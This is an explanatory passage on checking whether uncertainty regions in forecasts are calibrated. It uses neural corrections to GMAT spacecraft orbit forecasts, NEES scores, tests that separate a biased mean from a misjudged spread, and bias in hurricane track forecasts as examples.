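Shahid, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Probabilistic Correctors for Uncertainty-Aware Physics-Based Spacecraft Trajectory Forecasting*, used a score of this kind on real satellite data from six periods in 2017. NASA's General Mission Analysis Tool (GMAT) first forecast each orbit from the laws of physics. A neural network then used GMAT's recent errors to predict the mean and covariance matrix of its future errors at each moment. The mean shifts GMAT's forecast, and the covariance determines the region around the shifted forecast. Neither program received new observations during the forecast.

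The table gives averages over the six periods for the most general version of the network. The squared errors are in the paper's units.

| Horizon | Squared error, GMAT alone | Squared error, corrected | Calibration score, corrected (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 h 40 min | 0.0111 | 0.0037 | 0.42 |
| 1 day 9 h 20 min | 0.0384 | 0.0113 | 0.58 |
| 2 days 18 h 40 min | 0.1374 | 0.0406 | 0.82 |
| 4 days | 0.2704 | 0.0967 | 1.15 |

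The correction reduced the squared error by about two-thirds at every horizon. In this study, GMAT alone produced a single path without a region, so it has no calibration score. The results therefore do not show whether the network's regions are better calibrated than those from a covariance carried forward through the equations of motion.

The target of 1 is correct because the researchers divide d² by 3, the number of dimensions, and by ν/(ν − 2). The second factor is needed because the network predicts a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The number ν controls how heavy the tails are, and the researchers keep it above 4.5, so without the two divisions the target would lie between 3 and 5.4. The paper's first theorem omits the Student-t factor and gives the undivided average as exactly 3.

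The same factor also affects the size of the regions. The paper defines them with the chi-squared threshold for a Gaussian, which is 7.81 for a 95 percent region in three dimensions. For a Student-t distribution with ν = 4.5, the correct threshold is 17.7. If the predicted matrix were used in the formula without adjustment, the region would contain only 82 percent of positions, even with a perfect calibration score.

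The forecasts change from underconfident to slightly overconfident as the horizon grows. If only the spread is wrong, a score of 0.42 means the standard deviations are 54 percent too large, and 1.15 means they are 7 percent too small. According to the paper, each score is an average over all times up to its horizon. If the 2.8-day and four-day scores use the same evenly spaced forecasts, the score for the final 29 hours must be about 1.9, which implies standard deviations 27 percent too small. The four-day score is close to 1 partly because early regions that were too large offset later ones that were too small.

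Four-day scores also varied between periods, from 0.83 in August to 1.47 in February. The paper lists an average of 1.14 for a simpler version of the network, but that version's scores for the six periods average 0.97, so even the direction of its error is uncertain.

Shahid and colleagues also tested two networks that did not predict a covariance, so their spread came only from differences between random samples. Their four-day scores were about 3,400 and 20,000, which correspond to standard deviations 58 and 141 times too small. This spread leaves out most of the uncertainty, as does disagreement among the networks of an ensemble.

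Regions that are too large can also be dangerous for spacecraft. Suppose two satellites are forecast to pass 100 metres apart, and they collide if they come within 5 metres. If the correct standard deviation of their separation is 100 metres in each direction across their paths, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 1,300. A forecast with a standard deviation of 1,000 metres would give 1 in 80,000, and one with 30 metres would give 1 in 18,000. In either case, operators who move a satellite only when the collision probability exceeds a threshold could ignore a real danger.

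### Separating a biased mean from a misjudged spread

An average NEES above its target can mean that the region is too small or in the wrong place. *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (Yan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected value in D dimensions for each fault. If the predicted covariance is ρ times the true one, the average is D/ρ. If the covariance Σ is right but the mean is off by a constant vector b, the average is D + bᵀΣ⁻¹b.

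The two formulas can give the same number. In the table, every filter works in two dimensions, and the bias is in units of the true standard deviation.

| Predicted ÷ true standard deviation | Bias | Average NEES | Coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.13 | 85% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 3.13 | 86% |
| 1.25 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 96% |

Neither NEES nor coverage distinguishes the filter whose spread is too small from the one whose mean is biased, although the two need different repairs. The first filter's regions need 56 percent more area. The second filter's regions will have the right coverage at their present size once they are shifted to remove the bias. The filter in the last row passes both tests because its oversized regions compensate for its bias.

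Yan and colleagues therefore test for bias first. They convert each error to units of the predicted spread. Without a bias, an error in one direction should be as likely as the same error in the opposite direction. They measure how far the errors depart from this symmetry. Then they reverse the signs of randomly chosen errors and measure again, repeating this step at least 1,000 times. If the original errors are less symmetric than nearly all the altered sets, the filter is probably biased.

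The method then subtracts the average error and assesses the size of the remaining spread by combining several scores, including NLL, which penalizes small regions more heavily, and the energy score, which penalizes large ones more heavily. In simulations of six situations, the method identified the fault in 80 to 100 percent of cases. On real data from a radio positioning system, it found both a bias and regions that were too large while the receiver was stationary, a combination that NEES missed.

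A simple check for bias is to average the signed errors in each direction. Over 50 independent runs, an unbiased filter's average error has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations in each direction. A bias of 1.06 standard deviations would be more than seven times that.

Averaging errors with their directions also reveals bias in hurricane forecasts. The official five-day Atlantic forecasts for 2025 were on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast. The average size of the error was 162 nautical miles, so much of that season's error was a shift in a common direction. For 2020 to 2024, the corresponding figures were 11 and 185 nautical miles, so forecasters could not have used those seasons to correct the 2025 bias. The spread shown by the cone's circles includes such seasonal biases.

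A sign-reversal test on the 2025 forecasts would have to reverse the signs of all of a storm's errors together, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. The season had at most 13 storms, so one or two long-lived ones could account for most of the apparent bias.
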